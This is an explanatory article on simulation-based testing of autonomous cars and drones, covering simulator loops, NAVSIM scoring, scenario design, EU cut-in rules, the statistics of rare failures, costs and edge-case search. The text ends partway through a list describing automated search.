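# Simulation-based testing of autonomous drones and vehicles

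## What a simulated test of a drone or car consists of

In simulation-based testing of autonomous vehicles, developers run the software that drives a car or flies a drone in a computer model of the world and check how the vehicle behaves. They use it alongside test tracks, trial flights and public roads, especially for situations too rare or dangerous to stage with real machines.

The system under test is the software whose behaviour the test examines. It can be all the software between the camera and the steering, or a single part, such as the planner that picks the vehicle's path. The test also needs a simulator to stand in for the vehicle and its surroundings, a scenario that specifies what happens in the simulation, and a rule for deciding whether the run passed.

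### The loop

A simulator runs in small time steps and completes one loop per step. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a lorry stopped 50 m ahead, with a time step of 0.1 seconds.

1. The simulator holds the state of the world: where everything is, how fast it is moving, how hard it is raining.
2. From that state it computes what the car's sensors would pick up, for instance a camera image with a lorry in it.
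3. The driving software receives this data as it would on the road and issues a command. Here it brakes at 6 m/s².
4. A physics model of the car works out the effect. In a tenth of a second the car covers 1.97 m and slows to 19.4 m/s.
5. The simulator updates the state, with the lorry now 48.03 m away, and the next step begins.

If the software keeps braking this hard, the car stops after about 33 steps, 16.7 m short of the lorry. If the software had failed to detect the lorry in the first ten images, the car would have travelled 20 m before braking and would have hit it.

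Drone tests run the same way. PX4 is an open-source autopilot widely used in the drone industry. According to *Simulation*, a page of PX4's documentation, the simulator sends PX4 a time-stamped message of sensor readings. PX4 estimates the drone's position and orientation from those readings, computes motor commands and sends them back. The simulator waits for the commands, then advances the physics and computes the next readings. This arrangement, in which each side waits for the other, is called lockstep. It allows simulated time to run faster than real time, by around 6 to 10 times on a powerful desktop computer. The simulator also reports the drone's true position and speed, which are unavailable on a real flight, so developers can see how far off PX4's estimates are.

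### How much of the real machine takes part

In model-in-the-loop testing, engineers run a high-level model of an algorithm on an ordinary computer, usually before the code is finished. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real control software runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges data with a simulated vehicle and world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing keeps the simulation but runs the software on the vehicle's own computer, or attaches real sensors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines all three, as well as vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car moves on a track or test bench among virtual traffic.

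Software-in-the-loop testing needs no vehicle parts, but it hides some faults. *Effects of Model Specific Parameters on the Development of Custom Module* (2023), a study of PX4 add-ons, notes that a desktop operating system does not guarantee timing the way a flight computer's does, so code that ran well on the desktop may suffer delays or lose data on the drone. It also notes that simulated sensors give smoother readings than real ones.

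Running the software on a real flight controller exercises more of the flight code and can reveal faults that a desktop computer would mask, according to PX4's *Hardware Simulation*. PX4 blocks the real motors during such a test, so the propellers stay still. The physics simulation can run on a separate computer or on the flight controller itself. Running it on the controller is simpler to set up but supplies no camera or lidar (laser ranging) data, so it can't be used to test a drone that avoids obstacles by sight.

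### Open loop, closed loop and NAVSIM

In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what happens next and what its sensors then receive. This requires new sensor data for wherever the software takes the vehicle, which is demanding to produce. Log replay is less demanding. Engineers feed a recorded drive or flight to the software and look at what it would have done. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's outputs don't affect the data it receives. If the software brakes in the third second, the images of the fourth second still come from a car that did not brake.

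Researchers usually scored an open-loop run by the distance between the path the software planned and the path the human driver took. The average of that distance over the planned path is called the average displacement error. This measure can give a worse plan a better score. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from a research group whose members helped to build the benchmark described below, gives the example of a human driving at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h falls 8.3 m further behind the recording every second. Its error, sampled every half second for four seconds, averages 18.75 m. A plan that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 m, about a twentieth as large.

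Software can also score well on this measure without using the cameras. In nuScenes, a dataset that many researchers used for such tests, about 75% of the scenes are trivial straight driving, and a small neural network that ignored the cameras and extended the car's recent motion achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors. *NAVSIM* (Dauner et al., 2024) collected these complaints and proposed a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing.

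NAVSIM shows the software real sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and takes from it a plan for the next four seconds. It does not consult the software again. A simple controller and a model of the car's motion carry out the plan in steps of a tenth of a second, on a bird's-eye map, while the other road users follow their recorded tracks. The score then depends on what happened to the car and leaves the human's path out of it:

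$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC stands for no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Leaving the drivable area or causing a collision with another road user sets the whole score to zero, while hitting a static object halves it. EP is progress along the route, TTC is whether the car kept a safe time margin to others, and C is comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the achievable progress and does everything else right scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same plan fails to keep the safe time margin, it scores 0.50.

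Dauner and colleagues also removed the easy scenes. This lowered the score of a planner that only holds its speed and heading from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. In the test portion of the filtered set, a network given only the car's own motion and its navigation goal scored 65.6, while every system that used cameras scored above 83.

Dauner and colleagues tested whether such a short, unresponsive simulation predicts closed-loop driving. They ran 151 planners through a closed-loop simulator called nuPlan, and for every type of planner the NAVSIM score tracked the closed-loop result better than a score based on displacement did. The agreement was better when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds than when they lasted 15. Because nuPlan renders no camera images, these planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the test does not show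 how well the match holds for software that has to detect its surroundings from sensor data.

That last result is unsurprising, because errors compound. Suppose a planner drifts 20 cm towards the kerb every four seconds. NAVSIM restarts each scene from the recorded car's position, so the drift never exceeds 20 cm. In a closed loop it reaches a metre after 20 seconds, and by then the camera's view of the road is unlike most of the software's training data. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model and tests it on NAVSIM, also notes that the benchmark captures neither long interactions nor compounding errors. Dauner and colleagues themselves urged developers to use closed-loop simulators as well, and the organisers of the NAVSIM contests have since started a contest on AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator.

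### Where the simulated world comes from

A closed-loop test of software that relies on cameras needs images from places where no camera has been. Simulators produce them in three ways.

The oldest way to make a simulated world is to build it by hand, as for a video game, and let a graphics engine draw it. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and AirSim, which Microsoft released for both drones and cars, both run on the Unreal game engine. Gazebo, the simulator most closely tied to PX4, comes from robotics, but people build its worlds in the same way. It models gravity, light and wind. The tester controls everything in these worlds and can put a lorry anywhere, but the drawn images and simulated lidar data differ from what real sensors record.

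Other simulators reconstruct scenes from recordings. HUGSIM does this with Gaussian splatting, which fits many small translucent blobs of colour to a set of photographs until together they look like the scene. A computer can then draw the scene from new positions. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) used HUGSIM to test planners trained only on NAVSIM. At each step, the simulator moves the car according to the planner's output, and the surrounding vehicles react.

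In a generated world, a neural network trained on large amounts of video and driving data produces the sensor data directly, moment by moment, in response to the vehicle's actions. The Waymo World Model is one such network.

### Scenarios, operating conditions and the rule for passing

A simulator needs a scenario, which describes a situation and how it unfolds. Most of the field classifies scenarios by how specific they are, using a scheme from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss, such as a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario turns that description into quantities and gives each a range. In this example, the quantities are the lane width, the radius of the bend and the positions of the two vehicles. A logical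 scenario can also include how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions such as the truck always being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario picks one value for each quantity and is the only kind that can be run.

*SceML* (2021), which introduces a graphical tool for drawing up scenarios, gives a small numerical example. The functional scenario is a car turning right at a junction while a bicycle crosses. The logical scenario allows a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 m, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. One concrete scenario uses the values 3.0 m, 1.3 m/s and 1.0 m/s. Stepping through each range in tenths gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and a realistic junction has far more than three quantities to vary.

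*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that even a concrete scenario leaves open what the tested vehicle does, because the test is meant to find that out. The 1.3 m/s above can therefore only be the car's speed at the start. People call two kinds of scenario concrete, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes them: one fixes a list of attributes, such as a speed and a lane width, and the other fixes whole trajectories.

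The scenarios a test needs depend on the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, including places, speeds, weather and time of day. A shuttle designed for a fenced site in daylight doesn't need scenarios set at motorway junctions at night, but it does need some set at dusk, when it should detect that it is about to leave its domain and stop safely.

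The remaining piece is the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. The choice of oracle matters, as the displacement error shows, because the same swerve off the road scores well under one rule and zero under another.

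### A drone among boxes

Aerialist is a test bench, a program that automates the setting up, running and analysis of tests, for drones that fly on PX4. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024), in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*, describe a test as a short text file with four parts:

- the drone's settings, including its mission
- the environment, such as the choice of simulator, the obstacles and the wind
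- the commands that a pilot or ground station sends during the flight, each with its time
- optionally, an expectation, in the form of a recorded flight that the test flight should follow closely

Aerialist uses this file to build the world in Gazebo, compile and configure PX4, and send the commands on schedule. It monitors the drone's state during the flight and analyses the log afterwards.

The expectation is a displacement oracle. It suits a test meant to reproduce a real flight, but it would suit obstacle avoidance badly, because a safe detour would count against the drone. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on Aerialist that used a safety distance instead. The drone had to fly a mission of three to six waypoints by itself and stay at least 1.5 m from each of up to four boxes. The boxes stood on the ground and were more than 10 m tall,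 higher than the drone's flight height, so that it could not fly over them.

In an example with invented values, a drone flies a triangular mission, and two 15 m tall boxes stand 5 m apart on the first leg. A drone that flies through the middle of the gap has 2.5 m on either side, measured from its centre, and passes. If the boxes are only 2.8 m apart, even a perfectly centred flight comes within 1.4 m of both, which is too close to pass, so the software must take the drone around them. Flying through the gap is then a failure even if the drone completes its mission without touching either box.

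The contest scored each run by how close the drone came to an obstacle: 1 point from 1 m up to 1.5 m, 2 points from 0.25 m up to 1 m, and 5 points for anything closer. The points went to the programs that generated the obstacle layouts, so a worse flight earned more. Each test ran five times because the drone's path varies between runs, even in the same world. If the closest approaches were 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8 and 0.9 m, the runs would earn 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2 points, an average of 0.6.

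### A car that cuts in

In the road example, the functional scenario is that a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of an automated one. The logical scenario might have a speed difference of 10 to 60 km/h and a gap of 2 to 30 m, measured from the front of the automated car to the rear of the other. In one concrete scenario, the automated car travels at 80 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, with a gap of 10 m.

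The oracle cannot simply be "no collision", because a car can cut in so close that no braking would help. The EU regulation of 2022 draws the line with the time to collision: how long until the vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 10 m ÷ 8.33 m/s = 1.2 s. The test computes it once, when the other car is more than 30 cm into the lane. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the value is above

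$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where v_rel is the closing speed, β the strongest braking the rule assumes (6 m/s²), ρ the time the system needs to start braking (0.1 s) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 s). For a closing speed of 8.33 m/s this gives 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 s. In metres, the car loses about 2.1 m of gap before the brakes bite fully and another 5.8 m while it sheds the extra speed, so it needs 7.9 m. It has 10 m. A collision in this run is a failure.

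The rule assumes much gentler braking, 2.4 m/s², for vehicles whose passengers stand or wear no seat belt, and the line moves a long way:

| Speed difference | Passengers belted | Standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

An automated bus with standing passengers could therefore hit the other car in the same concrete scenario, with its 1.2 s, without breaking this requirement. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in, so the scenario has to control what hides that car. The thresholds are the same in all weather, so adding rain to the test doesn't relax them.

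The operational design domain can change the verdict too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets separate terms for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid every collision with anything that cuts into its path. If the closing speed is 20 km/h and the gap is 3 m, the time to collision is 0.54 s. This is below the general limit of 0.71 s, so a collision would not count against an ordinary automated car, but a car on valet parking would fail. To pass, its software must already be driving slowly enough to stop within 3 m.

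## Why developers simulate: cost, safety and the arithmetic of rare events

Engineers could stage the cut-in or the flight between boxes with real machines instead of simulating them. But dangerous events are rare, so waiting for them on the road takes too long, and staging them puts people and equipment at risk. Simulated runs are cheap and harmless, and many can go on at once. These claims are broadly right, but they all need qualifying, especially the one about simulated runs.

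### How rare dangerous events are

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, used these rates to calculate how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe.

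Testers could count crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are far more common. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, arguing that seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in many crashes. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do.

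The shortcut also assumes that crashes of driverless cars turn serious as often as crashes of human drivers, which may not be true. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but 95% fewer serious ones. In this case, the shortcut would have underestimated the cars' safety. It would overestimate the safety of cars whose software brakes well in traffic but has one rare, lethal fault.

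### How far a car must drive without a failure

Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester who wants to show that the failure rate is below r has to rule out luck, because a car with a rate of exactly r will still produce a clean record with probability e^(−rn). For a confidence level C, the tester drives until that probability has fallen to 1 − C:

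$$e^{-rn} = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so the car must cover about three times the average distance between failures. For US road deaths, this distance is 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

Drone operators count in flight hours, but the formula is the same. Suppose a drone may crash no more than once per 100,000 hours. Showing this takes 2.996 ÷ 10⁻⁵, or about 300,000 hours without a crash. A hundred drones each flying four hours a day would need a little over two years.

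The delivery company Wing has completed well over a million deliveries, according to its *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, but each flight is short. Wing's *A Bigger Aircraft for Bigger Orders* (2024) gives a round-trip range of 12 miles and a cruising speed of about 65 mph for its newer model, so a delivery involves at most 11 minutes of cruising. A million such deliveries add up to less than 185,000 hours, excluding hovering. Even with no crashes, that would only be enough to show a crash rate below one per 62,000 hours.

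These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths occur during testing. A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe has only about a 75% chance. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate when some failures occur. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures, because the relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to its square root. At the fatality rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. Showing that a car is slightly safer than a human driver would take even more miles.

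| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in truth 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

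### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

The 12.5-year estimate assumed a fleet of 100 cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that this was already more than any known fleet had at the time, but that 10,000 cars would cover the same distance in about six weeks. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example.

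That is enough for the reductions in injuries that Waymo reports to be statistically significant. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

At the 2013 national rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so a low count would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

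The national rate isn't quite the right comparison either, because Waymo drove its miles in and around five cities, very few of them on freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Under Thomas's condition, the record is good evidence about surface streets in Phoenix and almost none about snow-covered freeways. Dividing the miles by condition also shrinks the sample quickly. If 5% of the miles were driven in rain (an invented share), that would be 13.6 million miles, over which we would expect 0.15 deaths at the national rate.

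### Why new software reopens the question

The formula applies only if r stays constant over all n miles, and a software update can change it. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and its fleet covers 10 million miles a month. If nobody dies, each version's record shows only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit 27 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock expected that confirming a change in performance would itself take many millions of miles.

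Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them up would reduce statistical power. The company points out that safety researchers also pool data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. It judges each new release separately through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. This seems reasonable, but the pooled record measures how safe the cars have been on average, so it is weaker evidence about the newest release.

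Resetting the mile count to zero after every update would be too strict, because an update usually leaves most of the software unchanged. How much the old miles still count depends on how similarly the new version behaves, which those miles can't show. Engineers can learn a good deal about this by running both versions through the same simulated situations. This comparison takes days instead of years, and it may be the best reason to simulate.

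### Staging danger on purpose

Developers can stage a dangerous event on a test track instead of waiting for one to happen. Staging the cut-in from the previous section, however, puts a person in a car 10 m ahead of a vehicle whose software may not brake.

Testing an unproven driving system with inattentive drivers on a motorway would be reckless. General Motors (GM) is developing a system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a GM researcher playing Candy Crush on a tablet in a real Cadillac, inside a simulator that surrounds the car with a virtual road. Hundreds of volunteers have taken part in such drives while instruments recorded their eye movements and stress.

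However, a real car can be tested without real traffic around it. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, it can brake for virtual traffic, and no one is hurt if it drives through a virtual cyclist. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, announced that outside researchers would be able to run such tests remotely, combining its simulation with its track. This method keeps the real tyres and brakes in the test and removes most of the danger, so danger alone is a poor argument against track testing. Track testing is still slow, because a real car drives in real time and can only do one run after another.

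Small drones pose less danger to people. Wing's drones are light and mostly foam, and one that hits a box above an empty field hurts nobody. The developer loses the drone and an afternoon. Safety is again a strong reason to simulate when the aircraft is heavy or flies over a town.

### What a run costs

Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track* lists the prices that have applied since November 2025:

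| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole track, full day | $4,506 | $8,652 |
| Use of an Mcity vehicle, full day | $918 | $1,760 |
| Driver, per hour | $85 | $163 |
| Technician, per hour | $85 | $163 |

The case of a car turning right across a bicycle's path had 605 concrete scenarios. A team that completes one run every ten minutes for eight hours a day can do 48 runs a day, so the whole set takes 13 days. With one hired driver and the team's own car, a day costs $5,186 for a member and $9,956 for a non-member, or $108 and $207 a run. The whole set costs about $67,000 or $129,000, excluding the cost of engineers and a dummy cyclist that can withstand being hit.

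Public prices for flight tests and simulated runs are scarce, so this estimate of the cost of simulation assumes that a cloud computer with a suitable graphics processor costs $2 an hour. The 605 CARLA runs described in the section on repeatability averaged 13 minutes each. At that length, one run would cost 43 cents and all 605 about $260. A hundred computers would finish them in an hour and a half.

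That makes a simulated run several hundred times cheaper, not counting the cost of building the simulation. If building the simulated junction and a good model of the car cost $100,000 (also an invented figure), a non-member of Mcity would break even after about 480 runs and a member after about 930. A company that reuses the junction for every software release will pass those numbers in a week, but a small team testing one question on one robot may never reach them.

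Computing also costs money at scale. At 25 mph, 275 million miles is 11 million hours of driving. Simulating that in real time on a thousand computers would take 15 months and, at $2 per computer-hour, cost $22 million. Drones without cameras take less computing to simulate. With PX4 running at ten times real speed, 100 computers could simulate 300,000 flight hours in under two weeks.

Even Waymo builds smaller, more efficient versions of its simulator models so that it can run as many tests as it needs, as described in its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Developers also avoid simulating ordinary driving mile by mile. With a technique called importance sampling, they can run dangerous situations more often than these occur in traffic and correct for the difference afterwards.

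Accuracy also costs money. In an interview for *Can virtual testing meet robust validation requirements?* (Grant, 2024), Matt Daley of the simulation company rFpro said that accurate simulations often aren't simple, easy or fast to run. rFpro's simulations can't run in real time when they compute realistic reflections, shadows and motion blur for cameras, and the company employs people whose sole job is to document the simulation and compare it with real-world data. Nora Harlammert of dSpace, another supplier, said that developers must keep collecting data on test drives to check the models as well as the vehicle.

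### What robotics developers said

Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, surveyed 82 robotics developers in November 2019. About 85% had used simulation for testing. Yet 28 of the 82 had at some point decided against simulation for a project, and they could give several reasons:

| Reason for not simulating | Developers (of 28) |
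|---|---|
| Lack of time or resources | 15 |
| Not realistic or accurate enough | 15 |
| Lack of expertise | 6 |
| No simulator for the robot | 4 |
| Too much time or computing power needed | 2 |

The effort of getting started put off as many respondents as the lack of realism did, while the cost of computing put off very few. One respondent found it "easier and more accurate" to test on a physical system. Another rarely simulated because setting up an environment was too much work. Several described building scenes and robot models by hand, which was slow and introduced mistakes.

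Among developers who did simulate, computing was a more common complaint. One found that simulating several cameras at full resolution and a high frame rate was too slow to be practical. Others mentioned the price of cloud servers with graphics processors, licence fees that small companies struggled to pay, and Gazebo slowing down sharply as the number of objects grew.

Automating the tests took up still more of the engineers' time. Of 42 developers who had tried to include simulation in their automated tests, 33 ran into difficulties. One team had to plug a physical display into a server before the simulator would run properly. Another used a program that clicked the simulator's buttons, because there was no other way to start a test without a person present. Without automation, developers lose much of the advantage of running inexpensive simulations in parallel.

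Afzal and colleagues recruited through robotics forums, social media and university mailing lists, and everyone who completed the survey had used a simulator, so the percentages don't describe the whole industry. Most respondents had worked in academia, on many kinds of robots. The tools have also changed since 2019. The survey is most useful as a list of problems that teams without Waymo's budget run into. Those teams don't always need the most detailed simulator, because cheap, crude ones find many bugs on a first pass.

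### What a simulated mile is worth

Some companies publish how much they simulate. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported billions of virtual miles and nearly 200 million real driverless miles. GM wrote in October 2025 that it ran millions of closed-loop simulations a day, equal to more than 10,000 times the average US driver's daily time at the wheel. In March 2026, GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* gave the daily amount as tens of thousands of human driving days. Elsewhere, GM says it simulates roughly 100 years of human driving every day.

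GM's figures may all describe much the same effort. A hundred years of one person's ordinary driving is 36,500 driving days, or 36,500 hours at an hour a day. If "100 years" meant driving round the clock, the total would be 876,000 hours. Divided among two million runs, 36,500 hours is about 66 seconds per run. Runs that short can test an emergency stop well, but they leave little time for slow errors to build up.

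Less information is available about drones. Wing's *Simulation software engineer*, a job advertisement, asks for someone to build infrastructure that can handle millions of simulations a day. That figure is a goal rather than a count of simulations Wing has run.

None of these totals can go into the formula as n, because a simulated mile may provide far more information than a real one, or none at all. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles of driving. A thousand simulated versions of that event, each a tenth of a mile long, total 100 miles but contain as many such encounters as a billion miles of road. However, if the software and the simulator give the same result every time, repeating a scenario adds no information.

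Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These few well-chosen simulations give a kind of evidence about deaths that 271 million miles of driving have not yet produced. But a set of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle easily and software might not, so it cannot reveal a new kind of crash.

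The same gap limits any count, however large. The failure rate on the road is the sum of two parts:

$$r_{road} = r_{modelled} + r_{missing}$$

Simulation can measure only the first part, which comes from situations the simulator contains and renders accurately enough. A billion simulated miles of representative traffic without a death would put that part below 0.3 per 100 million miles, about a quarter of the human rate. If a hazard that nobody thought to model kills someone every 100 million miles, the total is still close to the human rate, and another billion simulated miles would not reveal the hazard.

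Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected more sharply to companies that use simulated data both to build their AI-generated worlds and to validate them. Validation against the same data would not catch errors in it.

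Waymo answered with its crash record on real roads. That record is good evidence about the cars but only indirect evidence about the simulator, because road testing and remote human assistance also contributed to it. Raquel Urtasun, who heads the self-driving vehicle company Waabi, defended the realism of her simulator with a paired comparison of simulated and real driving. Unlike a total of simulated miles, such a comparison bears directly on Cummings's objection. Urtasun also said that companies should have to prove this realism before regulators use simulated tests to decide which vehicles may be deployed.

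## Edge cases and how tests for them are found

A simulated mile is most useful when it contains a situation that the software handles badly. Developers find these situations by consulting experts, recreating events from recordings and accident reports, or running a program that searches for failures. Automated search can produce hundreds of failures in a few hours, but many are nearly identical or are crashes that no driver could have avoided.

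### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system under test may handle badly. An elephant on an American street is an example, because software trained on cars and pedestrians might wrongly predict how it will move. If tests show that the car stops for an elephant as it would for any large obstacle, the elephant is no longer an edge case, even though it is still rare.

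A cut-in on ice is an edge case of the other kind, in which two common conditions seldom coincide. In the earlier cut-in, the automated car needed 5.8 m to lose its extra speed on a dry road. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², it needs 35 m, but the gap was only 10 m. A cut-in on ice would be routine for a system designed for Norwegian winters, so whether a situation is an edge case also depends on the operational design domain.

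A hot-air balloon over a motorway is rare, but an autonomous vehicle does not need to react to it. It becomes an edge case only if the software might mistake it for an obstacle and brake hard in fast traffic.

Drones have edge cases of both kinds too. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog ran across the path. The drone started following the dog instead and crashed into a tree.

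In the strict engineering sense, a corner case has several quantities at the ends of their ranges at once, though people often use the term as a synonym for "edge case". For the car turning right across a bicycle's path, one corner is the narrowest lane with the fastest car and the fastest bicycle. Three quantities give 8 corners, and ten give 1,024. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that passing the corners that look hardest generally does not show that driving software will pass everywhere else, although it does for much hardware. For example, a car that brakes correctly for a fast bicycle may still misjudge a slow one.

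The "long tail" is the collection of all rare situations. If there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and each happens on average once in 100 million miles, a car will encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. But a fleet that has driven 100 million miles will still have missed about 3,700 of the kinds.

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance when a camera works correctly but the software misreads the image. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are dangerous. "Unknown unsafe" situations are those that the system would handle badly and that nobody has identified yet. They need not be rare, since a new system could have trouble with a common roadworks sign that nobody thought to test. Edge cases, by contrast, can already be well known.

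### Where test scenarios come from

Experts still write many scenarios by hand, especially for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure, in which a tester who knows how the aircraft flies reads the specification, invents scenarios, flies each one in a simulator and checks the result against the specification. This usually takes several days and covers only a limited set of situations. They instead trained a program to choose flight actions that make an autopilot break its specified rules, and it found such actions for ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot.

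Car developers commonly draw test scenarios from recorded drives and accident reports, according to a survey of test engineers cited in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Recorded situations are realistic, but most are uneventful, so scenarios drawn from them tend to be repetitive. Later sections cover reconstructed crashes and variations on real drone flights, which concentrate on the more useful recordings.

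Language models can turn accident reports into new test scenarios. AutoSimTest, which Duvvuru and colleagues built for small drones, uses several language-model agents. A developer types a request, such as a test of a search-and-rescue drone. One agent finds similar cases among 205 reported incidents from UK accident investigators, a NASA database and Wikipedia. It then writes a scenario with an environment, a mission and properties to check, and a person reviews the scenario. Other agents convert it into a mission file and simulator settings, and another analyses the flight log.

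Duvvuru and colleagues generated 25 scenarios, five for each of five uses of drones. Two of them rated every scenario as relevant and useful, but noted that many shared a "Similar Flavor". For example, avoiding obstacles while flying through flooded terrain is much the same test as avoiding them while flying through smoke. The average overlap between scenarios, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), ranged from 0.24 for search and rescue to 0.54 for package delivery. Such a measure probably understates the repetition, because descriptions of floods and smoke differ even if the drone does the same thing in both.

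The ratings are also weak evidence, because the raters had built the system and did not measure how many faults the 25 scenarios exposed. The agents ran on a 14-billion-parameter model that was small even at the time, and current models may well produce more varied scenarios. The human reviewer would still have to notice when two scenarios test the same thing.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates the scene itself. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos, so it can show things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo published scenes with an elephant, a lion, a tornado, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe what they want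 in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo has not published figures on how its software drove in these scenes, so they show only what the model can generate. Engineers can also request only situations they have already thought of, such as an encounter with an elephant. Generated worlds are therefore most useful for situations that developers know about but can't record.

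### How automated search works

Search-based testing can find combinations that nobody thought of, although only within the ranges that the tester sets. It treats the hunt for failures as an optimisation problem:

1. The tester chooses the parameters and their ranges, which is to say a logical scenario. The earlier cut-in had a speed difference of 10 to 60 km/h and a gap of 2 to 30 m.
2. The tester chooses a score for how close a run came to failure, called the fitness function. A plain pass or fail isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.
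3. The program runs a first batch of scenarios, spread across the ranges.
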